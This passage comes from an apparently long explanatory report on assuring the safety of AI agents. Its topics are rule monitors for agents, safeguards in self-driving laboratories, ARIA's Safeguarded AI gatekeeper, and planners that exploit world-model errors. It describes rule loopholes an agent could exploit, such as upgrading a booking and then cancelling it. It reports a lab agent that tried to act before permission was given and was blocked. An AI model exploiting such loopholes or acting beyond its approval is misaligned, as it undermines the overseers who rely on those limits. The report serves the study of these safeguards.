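Soteria's perfect record means that the agents obeyed the rules as written, because the monitor and the scoring used the same rules. A language model drafted the rules from policy documents and tool descriptions, then He and colleagues compared them with the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours for each of the three sets of tasks and produced 98 rules in total. While auditing the results, they still found rules they had encoded wrongly or left out.

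The published rules still contain gaps. The airline's policy allows compensation of $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but the formula accepts either amount in both cases, so a family of four with a delayed flight could receive $400 instead of $200. In another case, an unguarded agent upgraded a booking to business class because business bookings can be cancelled. The policy does not permit this workaround, according to He and colleagues, but their printed rules would allow it if the agent looked up the booking again after the upgrade and confirmed that the passenger had not yet flown.

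A single wrong label in a Petri net can be easy to miss. If the modeller wrongly marks the completion of a rollout as something the supervisor can refuse, the simpler release process appears able to deploy safely, even though with the correct label no safe supervisor can deploy.

Rules that are too loose may go unnoticed until someone exploits them, whereas engineers tend to notice overly strict rules because legitimate work stops. Engineers therefore have to look for loose rules by testing cases that ought to fail. *Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks* (Flandre, Nwala and Giabbanelli, 2026) reports such a test of a checker that applies 12 structural rules to a workflow before it runs. One rule requires that users can still appeal after a ban, which is impossible if the ban also blocks the page where they would write the appeal. The researchers planted flaws in 24 of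 48 workflows, and the checker found them all. It also found the expected flaws in 168 rearranged versions. Every planted flaw broke one of the 12 rules, so the test shows that the checker applies its rules correctly, but not that the rules cover the mistakes people make in practice.

Dantas and colleagues report that AgentProof, another checker of this kind, found structural defects in 27% of 18 real workflows, and that 55% failed a rule about human approval. Of the ten agent platforms that Flandre and colleagues compared, only LangGraph and CrewAI check the structure of a multi-agent workflow before it runs, so few developers would get a warning from their tools.

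Letting a language model write the rules saves work but adds another source of error. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations into a formal planning language had valid syntax, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. Current models probably do better, but a verifier will still accept a well-formed rule with the wrong meaning.

People who know the policy can find such errors without reading formulas if engineers show them what the rules permit. An airline employee who sees the sequence "upgrade, look up, cancel" would probably spot the loophole. The release agent's supervisor permits only 30 markings, few enough for a release team to review each one and decide whether it should be possible.

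## Laboratories run by language models, optimisers, robots and chemists

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses each experiment, robots carry it out, and the result guides the next choice. Nobody knows the results beforehand, so nobody can list all the safe experiments in advance, whereas a release team can review every action its agent may take because it knows what each one does. Chemists set the aim and the limits, but they may be away when a robot starts an unsafe experiment, so the laboratory needs another way to stop it.

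### Who makes each decision

In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) writes that AI first controlled laboratory equipment directly in 1990. King credits Eve, a robot for early drug discovery, with the design that self-driving laboratories still follow. These laboratories repeat a cycle of designing an experiment, making the samples, testing them and analysing the results.

*La Agente Óptima* (Müller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a chemist states an aim in ordinary language, one language-model agent interprets it, and another writes a program for the campaign, a series of experiments with a single aim. An optimiser picks the settings for each experiment, and a robotic platform carries it out. The program repeats this loop and calls the language model back only when something needs interpreting. On one platform, separate software rejects settings outside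 the robot's current limits, and a technician must certify the layout of the vials before any chemistry starts. A five-day campaign on that platform raised the yield of a reaction from 30% to 59% in 23 experiments.

A language model could also pick the experiments itself, but Müller and colleagues cite two reasons for caution. Gupta and colleagues found that agents performed about as well with shuffled results as with real ones, apparently because they relied on their training rather than on the experiments. In a search for a catalyst, a language model kept to a narrow range of formulations and made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. An agent whose choices barely depend on measured yields may also fail to respond to a temperature that rises gradually from one run to the next.

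### Bayesian optimisation

Most of these laboratories use Bayesian optimisation, which suits experiments that are slow and expensive. One of its two parts, the surrogate model, is a world model that predicts the result of any proposed experiment from the results so far and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar results, so its uncertainty is small near past experiments and grows with distance from them.

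The acquisition rule turns each prediction into a score, and the laboratory runs the experiment with the highest score. One common rule is

score = μ + κσ

Here μ is the predicted yield, σ is the standard deviation of that prediction, and κ sets how much the search favours uncertain experiments. With κ at zero, the optimiser always picks the experiment with the highest predicted yield and may never find one that yields more. After each result, the program updates the surrogate and scores the candidates again.

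Suppose the optimiser has three candidates and κ is 1. A second surrogate predicts each candidate's peak temperature, with a standard deviation of 5 °C.

| Experiment | Predicted yield | Score | Predicted peak | Peak plus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% ± 2 | 62 | 88 °C | 98 °C |
| B | 55% ± 10 | 65 | 92 °C | 102 °C |
| C | 40% ± 5 | 45 | 75 °C | 85 °C |

On yield alone, the optimiser would run B. Its predicted yield is lower than A's, but the laboratory would learn more from it.

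### Safe Bayesian optimisation

If the reactor must stay below 100 °C, the optimiser needs a second rule. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. Constrained optimisation looks for a final recipe that meets the limit, but may break it along the way. Safe optimisation requires every experiment to meet the limit with high probability, including those that only explore. It admits an experiment only if

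predicted peak + 2σ ≤ 100 °C

A passes with a worst case of 98 °C and B fails with 102 °C, so the laboratory runs A. If that result reduces the uncertainty about B from 5 °C to 3 °C, B's worst case falls to 98 °C and B passes too. The set of permitted experiments can grow this way, but only from experiments already in it. According to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), these methods assume that someone supplies a safe starting point. In a laboratory, a chemist provides that starting point.

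The "worst case" in this rule is statistical. An experiment with a predicted peak of exactly 90 °C still has a 2.3% chance of exceeding 100 °C, if the errors are normally distributed. In a campaign of 50 such experiments with independent errors, the chance of at least one breach is 68%. Reducing that chance to 5% requires a margin of about 3.1 standard deviations, which lowers the highest permitted prediction from 90 °C to 84.5 °C.

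These figures also assume that the surrogate estimates its own uncertainty correctly. In a Gaussian process, that estimate depends on a length scale ℓ, which sets how quickly results may change as the settings change. Suppose the laboratory expected a peak of 88 °C and its only experiment so far reached exactly that, with negligible measurement error. A new experiment differs only in its flow rate, by d = 1 ml a minute. The surrogate again predicts 88 °C, with a standard deviation of

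σ = s·√(1 − e^(−d²/ℓ²))

where s is the uncertainty before any experiment, in this case 20 °C. With a length scale of 4 ml a minute, σ is 4.9 °C, the worst case is 98 °C, and the experiment goes ahead. With 2 ml a minute, σ is 9.4 °C, the worst case is 107 °C, and the rule refuses it. Programs often estimate the length scale from the data, and a dozen experiments may not be enough to tell 2 from 4. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization* cites a 2019 study in which wrong settings of this kind led to safety violations.

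A surrogate can also miss a hazard entirely. If every experiment so far stayed below 85 °C, the data contain no trace of a side reaction that starts at 90 °C and releases heat. More experiments below 85 °C would reduce the surrogate's estimated uncertainty without revealing that reaction. Safe optimisation is still useful. The bioprocess paper cites a trial on isotope separation in which it cut violations by about 80%. About a fifth of the violations remained, so there is reason to also have a safeguard that does not depend on the surrogate.

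### An agent that works within approved limits

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, November 2026) describes an agent that could run measurements but could not set its own limits. Researchers at the University of Toronto prepared a plate of 28 small wells by hand, with reactions that might produce a dye in 24 wells and controls in the other four. The agent, a language model with analysis tools, chose which well to measure next on an instrument that separates a sample's components and determines the mass of their molecules.

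Before the campaign, a researcher approved its objective, the permitted wells, the measurement method, the volume of each injection into the instrument and the maximum number of injections. The researcher also had to switch on the agent's permission to act. The agent could then choose the order of the wells, submit them, interpret the results, repeat failed measurements and end the campaign without asking again. The longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted almost eight and a half hours, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

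The agent could not approve a campaign, exceed the injection limit, measure an unregistered sample, take the instrument from another user, delete records or alter the log of its actions. Software outside the language model enforced these limits, partly on the laboratory's server and partly on the instrument's control computer.

The software refused or deferred 12 requests during the campaign, in which the agent made 465 tool calls. Most of these requests were minor mistakes, such as submitting a well that was already in the queue. One was an attempt to start a measurement before the researcher had given permission, and the agent then posted the request for the researcher to review. These refusals show that the gate handles ordinary errors, but they are little evidence of how it would handle an agent that someone has deliberately misled.

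A person bypassed the limits more easily than the agent did. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change was written directly to the database, outside the approval step. The campaign then used exactly 20 injections, so the original limit would have been enough. A safety case for this design has to cover everyone who can write to that database.

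The emergency stop withdraws the agent's permission to act, refuses new submissions and prevents new results from waking the agent until a person releases the stop. A separate Stop control cancels the agent's current turn. Neither control interrupts an injection that is already running. Liu and colleagues did not use either control during the campaign, and they did not test a case in which a predefined warning sign pauses the work and a person decides whether to resume.

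Letting an overheating reaction finish could cause harm, unlike letting a seven-minute measurement finish. Cutting all power might be worse, because the reaction may need cooling and stirring. Liu and colleagues want the agent to choose which samples to prepare next. To allow this, the laboratory would need a fallback for each process, specifying which pumps and heaters stop and which coolers, stirrers and fans keep running.

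Limits can also change how an agent works. In simulated campaigns that replayed the recorded measurements, the agent typically found the best well at about its seventh injection when the limit on injections was tight. In the one campaign with enough injections for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in order and reached the best one at the 21st. The extra injections only take time when the samples are already prepared, but if each injection were a new reaction, a generous limit would also mean more chances for an accident.

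### Tests of laboratory agents

Zhu and Cai describe a 2025 study of agents that designed experiments, operated equipment and analysed the results. Agents that answered questions about the field well did not reliably do good laboratory work.

*Labference* (2026) separates choosing the right action from carrying it out. In a weighing task, a robot controlled by a GPT model chose the correct weight in all ten trials but completed only eight, partly because it dropped weights. Robots with learned movement policies sometimes moved the wrong weight successfully. That error is harder to notice because nothing falls and the robot reports no fault.

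*LabApprentice* (2026), a study of an agent that programs a laboratory robot, shows how quickly newer agents can improve. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote programs for a robot arm and stored the useful ones for later tasks. In its first three attempts to pour water into two dishes, it never filled both to within half a gram of the target. It then measured that about 0.8 grams arrived after each command to stop, stored a rule to stop earlier, and succeeded in the next two attempts. It later met all eight criteria for a workflow lasting more than three and a half hours. In a comparison run without the stored programs, the robot cracked a mould and the operator stopped it. Each condition ran only once, so these results do not give a failure rate. Learning from overshoots is acceptable only with harmless liquids, so an agent should learn such rules before it handles anything dangerous.

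### Safe-SDL

*Safe-SDL* (Zhang, Que and colleagues, 2026) proposes a safety design for self-driving laboratories. A language model can write a syntactically correct command that is dangerous to carry out, so the design puts several checks between the plan and the equipment.

The operational design domain becomes a list of inequalities, cᵢ(x) ≤ 0, where x includes temperatures, pressures, positions and stocks of material. For the reactor above, one of them would be T − 100 ≤ 0. Control barrier functions, which kept the care robot at a distance from residents, adjust commands that would bring the equipment too close to a limit. Each operation also has to pass through six steps:

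1. The planner submits a request, with its reasons.
2. The software locks the equipment and records its current state.
3. A digital twin simulates the operation from start to finish.
4. A checker compares the whole simulated course with the limits.
5. The equipment carries out the operation, and the software aborts it if the measurements depart too far from the prediction.
6. The software confirms the result and releases the locks.

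The simulation has to cover the whole reaction, because the temperature can begin and end at 40 °C and exceed 100 °C in between. In the main example, the planner proposed adding a catalyst all at once. The twin predicted a spike to 300 °C, and the checker rejected the request. The planner then proposed adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which passed.

This example shows how the mechanism works but not how often it would miss a hazard. The twin could predict the spike only because it included the heat of that reaction. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that new reactions may need cautious assumptions until someone has measured them, and many laboratories want to study new reactions. They propose measuring incidents per hour, false alarms and the delay between detecting a hazard and acting on it. Such measurements from working laboratories would be stronger evidence than a single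 rejected command.

*Safe-SDL* also defines six levels of autonomy, from 0 (manual) to 5 (fully autonomous, which Zhang and colleagues consider out of reach for now). At level 2 a person watches continuously, and at level 3 the system works alone within its operational design domain while a person stands by. A laboratory would move from level 2 to level 3 after a number of operations, typically hundreds, without an incident. That record is weak evidence of safety, since 300 operations without an incident are compatible with an incident rate of up to 1%. The record also needs to come from experiments like those the laboratory plans to run unsupervised.

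### Hazards between the parts

A number can lose its unit between the protocol and the robot. Suppose a protocol calls for 6 ml of a reagent at 5 ml an hour, but the program passes only the number 5 to a pump whose interface expects millilitres per minute. The addition takes 72 seconds instead of 72 minutes, and the reaction releases its heat sixty times faster than the chemist planned. This can happen even though the protocol is correct and the pump follows its command exactly. The interface should require a unit with every number, and the pump should have its own maximum rate.

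Real systems have similar weak points. One measuring platform in Müller's study returns results without an identifier, so a result could be attached to the wrong experiment. The researchers avoid this by running one experiment at a time. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that planned to lower eight pipette tips, spanning 72.0 mm, into a trough 71.2 mm long. A digital twin of the equipment rejected the plan before the robot moved, and the agent switched to seven tips.

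The same twin missed another fault. The agent programmed a series of twofold dilutions, but three of the four dyes became only about 1.4 to 1.5 times weaker at each step. The twin tracked volumes but did not model dense dye settling at the bottom of a well. The agent detected the discrepancy in the measurements, and a human operator found the cause on video.

An optimiser can steer towards a hazard that its model leaves out. Suppose the yield rises with temperature and the surrogates cover yield and temperature but not pressure. Each good result moves the next experiment towards hotter conditions, and the pressure rises with them. Safe Bayesian optimisation does not help, because it enforces only the limits that someone has given it. (Optimisers can also exploit errors in a world model, which the next case covers.)

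A model may also leave out people. For example, a robot arm plans its path while the aisle is empty, and then a colleague walks in to collect a sample. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Building Labs*, limit the speed of their robots, stop them when force sensors detect unexpected contact, and give people a separate control that stops the whole workflow. A force sensor reacts only after the arm has touched something, so the speed limit has to be low enough that this contact does no harm. An abrupt stop could still spill an open vessel, which is a reason to keep people out of the area while the robot carries one.

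### Interlocks, limits on authority and safety agents

A physical interlock directly prevents or stops a dangerous state, such as a switch that halts a robot when someone opens a door. Limits on authority restrict what an agent may do without a person's consent. A chemical-safety agent examines a proposed experiment for hazards. Liu and colleagues describe their own checks as operational rather than chemical, since the checks control what reaches the instrument but don't assess whether the experiment is hazardous. They suggest adding a safety agent called El Agente Seguro, which would assess hazards before a person approves the limits.

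The three safeguards would handle the hazards above differently:

| Hazard | Physical interlock | Limit on authority | Chemical-safety agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reagent arrives 60 times too fast | A temperature cut-out stops the pump, perhaps too late | Works if the software checks the rate in the pump's own units | Probably misses it, because the written protocol is correct |
| Optimiser moves towards high pressure | A relief valve opens at a set pressure | Works if the approved range excludes those conditions | May recognise the danger in advance |
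| Person enters during a run | A door switch stops the robot | No effect | No effect |
| Reaction produces a toxic substance | Works only with a suitable gas detector | Works if the limits cover permitted substances | May recognise the danger in advance |

Interlocks are the most dependable of the three because they don't depend on a correct prediction. A rupture disc, which bursts at a set pressure, works without software or electricity. Interlocks are also the only option for equipment that acts too fast for a person or a language model to intervene. *Safe-SDL* mentions a heating method that exceeds 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. But an interlock responds only to the quantity it measures, and often only after the experiment has gone wrong.

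Limits on authority act earlier, and can be stricter when the stakes are higher. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) relates an agent's risk to its authority, whether its actions are reversible, which substances and equipment it can affect, and the consequences of an error. Liu's agent only measured finished samples, so eight hours without supervision was reasonable. An agent that mixes reagents would need narrower limits. Bai and colleagues added another kind of limit by freezing a protocol of 236 commands after review, much as a digest ties an approval to one patch in the release workflow. Their software rejected any later change to the protocol, so any mistakes the reviewers had missed would have stayed in it.

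A safety agent can apply chemical knowledge that interlocks and budgets lack. Some of this work needs no language model. For example, ChemCrow, an earlier chemistry agent, checks requests against lists of controlled chemicals and standard hazard classes. Written laboratory rules are harder to enforce. *LabGuard* (2026) uses language models to turn them into guards that check a robot while it works. Its tests include 70 unsafe scenarios and 30 safe ones, which show whether the guards also block harmless work.

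*Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) recommends keeping safety enforcement independent of the language model whose output it checks, because a shared model would be a source of common-cause failure. A laboratory can also allow the safety agent to refuse experiments but never to relax an interlock or widen a limit, which reduces the damage a mistaken approval can do.

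Laboratory staff can test much of this without dangerous chemicals. Delley and colleagues ran their trials with dyes and water. Staff could use the same liquids when they deliberately send the pump a command in the wrong unit, open the door during a run and press the emergency stop with a vessel half full.

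## The Safeguarded AI programme and checks against a world model

Grid operators can't risk blacking out a city to test an AI agent's plan, so they have to judge whether the plan is safe before it runs. Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out to let them do this with a mathematical proof that the risk of harm stays below a stated limit. The programme's funding is £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

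*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the approach into three parts. A world model describes what may happen after each action. A safety specification defines mathematically which outcomes are acceptable and how often others may occur. A verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the agent meets the specification in that model. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, calls this arrangement a gatekeeper.

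Like Bloomfield and Rushby, Dalrymple and colleagues consider testing alone too weak, and they compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Like a theory of bridges, a world model helps only if it describes the real world.

### A plan for the evening peak

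Dalrymple's thesis lists power dispatch, matching supply to demand from minute to minute, among the possible applications. Suppose an agent is planning a regional grid's power supply from 5 pm to 6 pm. Forecast demand is 1,000 MW, and forecast wind power is 300 MW. Gas plants and a battery must supply the other 700 MW, and the battery can deliver up to 200 MW for the whole hour. Gas is expensive, so the agent proposes 560 MW from gas and 140 MW from the battery.

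Engineers have built the world model beforehand. In Dalrymple's scheme, AI models draft it from scientific papers, data and conversations with experts, and people review every change as programmers review code. In this world model, demand lies between 970 and 1,030 MW and wind power between 240 and 340 MW, with no assumption about which values are more likely. It also contains probabilities for equipment failures.

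The specification sets the acceptable risk, which Dalrymple wants the affected groups to decide through deliberation. In the thesis's example, the agent's chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be at most one in 10,000. On the grid, the harm could be a power cut, and "doing nothing" could mean keeping the operators' own schedule. A power cut that would also have happened under that schedule would not count as harm caused by the agent.

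The verifier looks for a case that breaks the plan, and finds one at high demand and low wind:

battery output needed = demand − wind − gas = 1,030 − 240 − 560 = 230 MW

This is 30 MW more than the battery can deliver. The verifier returns the counterexample, and the agent raises gas output to 620 MW. The worst case now needs 170 MW from the battery.

The certificate records this calculation and the reason no other case is worse, which is that the battery's share rises with demand and falls with wind. It also gives the chance that equipment failure causes a power cut the operators' schedule would have avoided, say 6 in 100,000, which is within the limit. Anyone can check these steps in a minute, even if an AI model needed hours to find the plan. Real certificates cover many more variables, but the principle is the same. An untrusted AI model searches for the proof, and a small program, which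 engineers have verified separately, checks the proof and rejects it if it contains a mistake.

Once the plan is running, software compares the measurements with the model. Dalrymple suggests using the black-box simplex architecture from the vehicle case, so a backup controller takes over if the verifier can't confirm in time that the next action is recoverable.

Suppose wind power falls to 200 MW at 5.20. The model excluded this, so the certificate no longer applies, although the battery can still cover the gap. The backup uses contracts that let the grid company disconnect up to 250 MW of factory demand. With 620 MW of gas and 200 MW from the battery, that is enough even if the wind stops. The backup is expensive, but it depends on fewer assumptions about the weather than the plan did. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that backups in self-driving cars also rely on weaker assumptions.

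### What the proof establishes

The proof covers every combination of demand and wind power in the model, which no series of tests could do because there are infinitely many. But it doesn't show that the ranges are right, that the model includes everything relevant, or that power cuts are the only harm that matters.

Suppose a brief voltage dip makes thousands of rooftop solar inverters switch off together, which adds 150 MW to the demand on the grid. With otherwise ordinary demand and wind, the battery would have to supply 230 MW, and some customers would lose power. If the model leaves out the inverters, this can happen even if the proof is correct.

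Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simple way to include doubt about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan with a proof of safety over n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For twelve five-minute steps and ε = 0.001, this is 98.8%. The remaining 1.2% is about 120 times the limit of one in 10,000. Even if the proof itself used up none of that limit, ε would have to be below about one in 120,000. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers would need records of about 360,000 five-minute predictions without an error, or nearly three and a half years' worth. They would also have to assume that errors are independent and that the grid doesn't change.

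The proof therefore shifts the need for evidence from the agent to the model. This can still save a lot of work, because engineers can use one model to check many agents, and well-tested physics supports part of the model. The period the guarantee covers also matters. If every hourly plan carried the full one-in-10,000 risk, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such power cut in a year would be 58%.

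The programme's leaders accept that the assurance depends on the assumptions. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second thesis (May 2026), Ammann writes that as proof search grows, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people must audit both carefully. Ammann wants software to help them by pointing out edge cases and hidden assumptions.

### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

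In the first thesis, which ARIA published in February 2024, Dalrymple's ambition went well beyond the grid. He hoped that the competing powers in AI would agree to use the most capable systems only under arrangements with quantitative safety guarantees. According to a simplified game-theoretic model, this might work if the restrictions lasted less than 15 years and still allowed more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. The programme itself was to demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one narrow field.

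Dalrymple wanted fields where scientists already understand the basics and the difficulty comes from the number of interacting parts. In radio networks, an agent could assign beams and channels to mobile users to reduce the transmitters' energy use. For driving, Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a world model that represents the car, other road users, the weather and the road layout. The specification would be a ranked set of rules, and monitors would check whether the car was still within its operational design domain.

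The electricity project, PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, aims to coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries. Agents that learn by trial and error could do this, but grid companies won't adopt them without safety guarantees. The project's two listed results from 2026 are a training method that coordinates many devices while accounting for network limits and uncertainty, and a controller that varies the power use of AI data centres to help steady the grid's frequency. PSAL Oxford doesn't mention a safety certificate for either, so they are advances in control rather than tests of the gatekeeper. Another team, from the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes.

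ARIA had also planned to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, the first phase paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the second phase close to the application deadline. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had exceeded expectations, that many of the abilities the money was meant to produce would probably soon arrive without it, and that ARIA would more likely than not have selected no team.

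ARIA later dropped the second phase of the physical application projects as well, and let the existing ones run to completion. Its reason was that progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". This weakened the original strategy, in which the gatekeeper was supposed to be a much safer way to offer powerful AI than general chat access.

Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The £18 million went to tools that let many AI agents write and check formal proofs. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real machines, among them a crewed helicopter.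 Verifying large software systems has required too much expert labour, but AI may change that.

Software is a sensible place to start because a program's code determines most of what it does, which leaves less room for the model to differ from reality. Some gap remains, though, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The shift to software also postpones the harder question of whether anyone can model a physical system such as a grid well enough for a certificate to be useful.

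### Predicting events and predicting the effects of actions

A world model can forecast well and still mislead an agent that acts on its forecasts. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, distinguishes predicting what is likely to happen from predicting what would happen if someone deliberately changed the conditions. For example, a model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility. Engineers assuring a car's safety need to know how worse visibility would affect it. They may not be able to work this out from driving records alone, because the records include drivers who slowed down because of the fog.

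Suppose that on the grid, high prices and high demand usually occur together because cold evenings raise both. A model trained on records of this grid can use the price to forecast demand quite accurately. But if the agent sets the price, the same model predicts that a lower price will reduce demand. An agent that wants to avoid a shortage would then cut the price, which would encourage people to use more electricity.

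A structural causal model avoids this mistake by giving each variable an equation in terms of its causes. To predict the effect of setting the price, a program replaces the price equation with the chosen value and recalculates everything that depends on the price. The cold still raises demand, but it no longer affects the price. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes using such models to describe the conditions in which an autonomous system can operate safely. Engineers still have to identify the right causes, and several causal explanations may fit the same records. A trial that changes prices for randomly chosen customers could help decide between them.

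Zou expects current world models to be an essential foundation for future systems, but objects that their designers mostly train them to predict, while assurance also needs explicit assumptions, causes and limits of use.

### Why a search finds overrated plans

The agent makes the world model's errors more dangerous by choosing the plan with the best score. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and the world model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero. The agent will choose the plan with the largest error in its favour.

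If Φ(x) is the probability that one error is below x standard deviations, the probability that all 100 are below x is Φ(x)¹⁰⁰. This equals one half at x = 2.46, which is the median of the largest error. The mean is 2.51, so the model's prediction for the chosen plan is too high by about 2.5 standard deviations on average. If the standard deviation of its errors in spare capacity is 20 MW, the chosen plan has on average about 50 MW less to spare than predicted. The average overestimate rises to 3.2 standard deviations with 1,000 plans and 3.9 with 10,000.

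Real differences between the plans weaken the effect. If their true quality also varies normally, with standard deviation s, and the errors have standard deviation e, the average overrating of the best of 100 plans is

2.51 · e² / √(s² + e²)

When the plans vary three times as much as the errors, this is only 0.8e. Uneven errors can make matters worse. Suppose 90 of the equally good plans stay in familiar conditions, while the other ten lead into unfamiliar ones where the errors are four times as large. One of those ten then scores highest about 95% of the time.

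In late 2026, *Search or Scoring?* studied planners that try many sequences of actions in a learned world model and pick the one whose predicted final image best matches the goal. In one setting, the score ranked a successful plan above a failed one 94% of the time when it was calculated from the image the simulator actually produced. With the model's predicted image, the figure was 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Far from the training data, the planner picked the actions that the model overrated most, and this tendency grew with a larger search. Where the model's errors were small, the planner failed because it had never tried the right action.

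*Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) formally separates model error from search error. Model error is the lowest failure rate any planner could achieve using only the model's scores and the same amount of computation. Search error is the rest of the planner's failure rate. A better optimiser can reduce search error, but an engineer who mistakes model error for search error might buy more computing power and get worse plans.

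*When More Planning Hurts* (2026), for example, used a simulated task in which a pusher had to move a block and then finish in the right place itself. At one planning step, it compared a plan refined over four rounds with one refined over twelve. The twelve-round plan had the better predicted score, but only the four-round plan succeeded. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale. In 7 of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

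By contrast, *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found no evidence that adding a gradient-based optimiser exploited the model's errors more than random sampling did. All the planners overestimated their returns by nearly the same amount, between 2.05 and 2.19 points for ten-step plans. Some overestimation was expected because of how the model was trained. Stronger optimisation therefore does not always make results worse, and engineers have to measure its effect for their own model and planner.

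Errors can also grow as a model predicts further ahead, because each prediction starts from the previous one. In *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, Parmar (2026) disturbed an input to two small learned models. One step later, the error in one model was 2.26 times as large as in a comparison without memory, but in the other it was only 0.65 times as large. The error after one step can therefore be a poor guide to the error over a whole plan.

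### Conservative models, verifiable models and monitors

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI have several answers to these problems, one of which is to make the model conservative. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to cover every effect relevant to safety and, where feasible, to allow for more possibilities than can really occur, as the wind range on the imaginary grid does. They would treat people the same way, so the model would allow for a car owner plugging in at any minute of the evening, without predicting which one.

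A conservative model protects against overrated plans, because a plan that must work at every wind speed in the range gains nothing from an optimistic wind forecast. But the limits have to hold for every plan the agent might choose. A margin of two standard deviations, as in the laboratory's rule for safe experiments, covers the error in about 98% of plans picked at random. If the agent takes the best-scoring of 100 equally good plans, however, the error exceeds that margin 90% of the time. Reducing this to 5% would require a margin of about 3.3 standard deviations.

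Wide margins are also expensive. If the plan itself had to work with no wind, the grid would need 830 MW of gas instead of 620 MW. A wider range for wind also would not account for solar inverters that the model leaves out.

Another answer is to train world models that a verifier can analyse. *New preprint*, from the University of Florida, reports that removing randomness from a learned model's internal representation made the model easier to verify but its images slightly less accurate. The researchers then transferred guarantees from the model to the real image-based system. This is direct evidence that a proof about a learned model can be useful outside the model, at least for that kind of system.

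*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that a model should also include a measure of how reliable it is in each region. For example, a delivery robot trains mainly in a warehouse's main corridor and then finds a shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but it has no data on the forklifts there, so the verifier should mark the route as uncertified. This would guard against the ten unfamiliar plans in the earlier calculation. The paper is a research agenda without experiments, and Delgrange notes that current estimates of model error often assume a fixed set of data or complete exploration.

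*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* offers a more immediate check. A second, small network infers which actions would produce the states the world model predicts. If these don't match the actions in the plan, the planner penalises the plan. The world model needs no retraining. The check can catch predictions that are inconsistent with the plan, but it can miss wrong predictions that are consistent with it, as in the case of the missing inverters.

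Monitoring is meant to deal with what the model leaves out. It worked when the wind fell because the change was measurable and the battery left time to respond. If 150 MW of solar power disappears within a second, a contract with a factory may be too slow to help. A monitor that relies on false measurements, like the grid gate in Xia's experiments, may not raise an alarm.

Critics also argue that the world is too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that any AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This reply is weak, since the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, in a form nobody can audit, and causing one blackout takes less knowledge than ruling out all of them. Their stronger reply is that every safety method depends on beliefs about the world, and a formal model at least makes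 them explicit. A simple physical guard usually depends on fewer beliefs, however, so it remains the better choice where it is sufficient.

### Long's objection

Everything so far assumes that engineers know what system they are assuring and where it will operate. Long (2026) questions this assumption for highly capable AI in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. Long, a doctoral student in the safety assurance group at the University of York, argues that anyone who applies the established methods to such a system immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems in agent foundations, the basic theory of what agents are and how they reason and pursue goals.

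The problems start with the first two steps, drawing the system boundary and setting the operational design domain. Long adds that a boundary can be too wide, which makes engineers responsible for risks they can't control.

Both steps are manageable for the grid agent, which only proposes outputs for gas plants and a battery. They would be much harder for an agent that can write software, start copies of itself and hire people. It isn't obvious whether a program the agent wrote belongs inside the boundary, and the agent could also change the conditions that the safety case assumed. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that powerful AI is likely to create new situations, so engineers should assume that conditions will differ from those in the tests.

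OpenAI acknowledges a similar difficulty in its September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which treat safety cases as an aspiration. OpenAI says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

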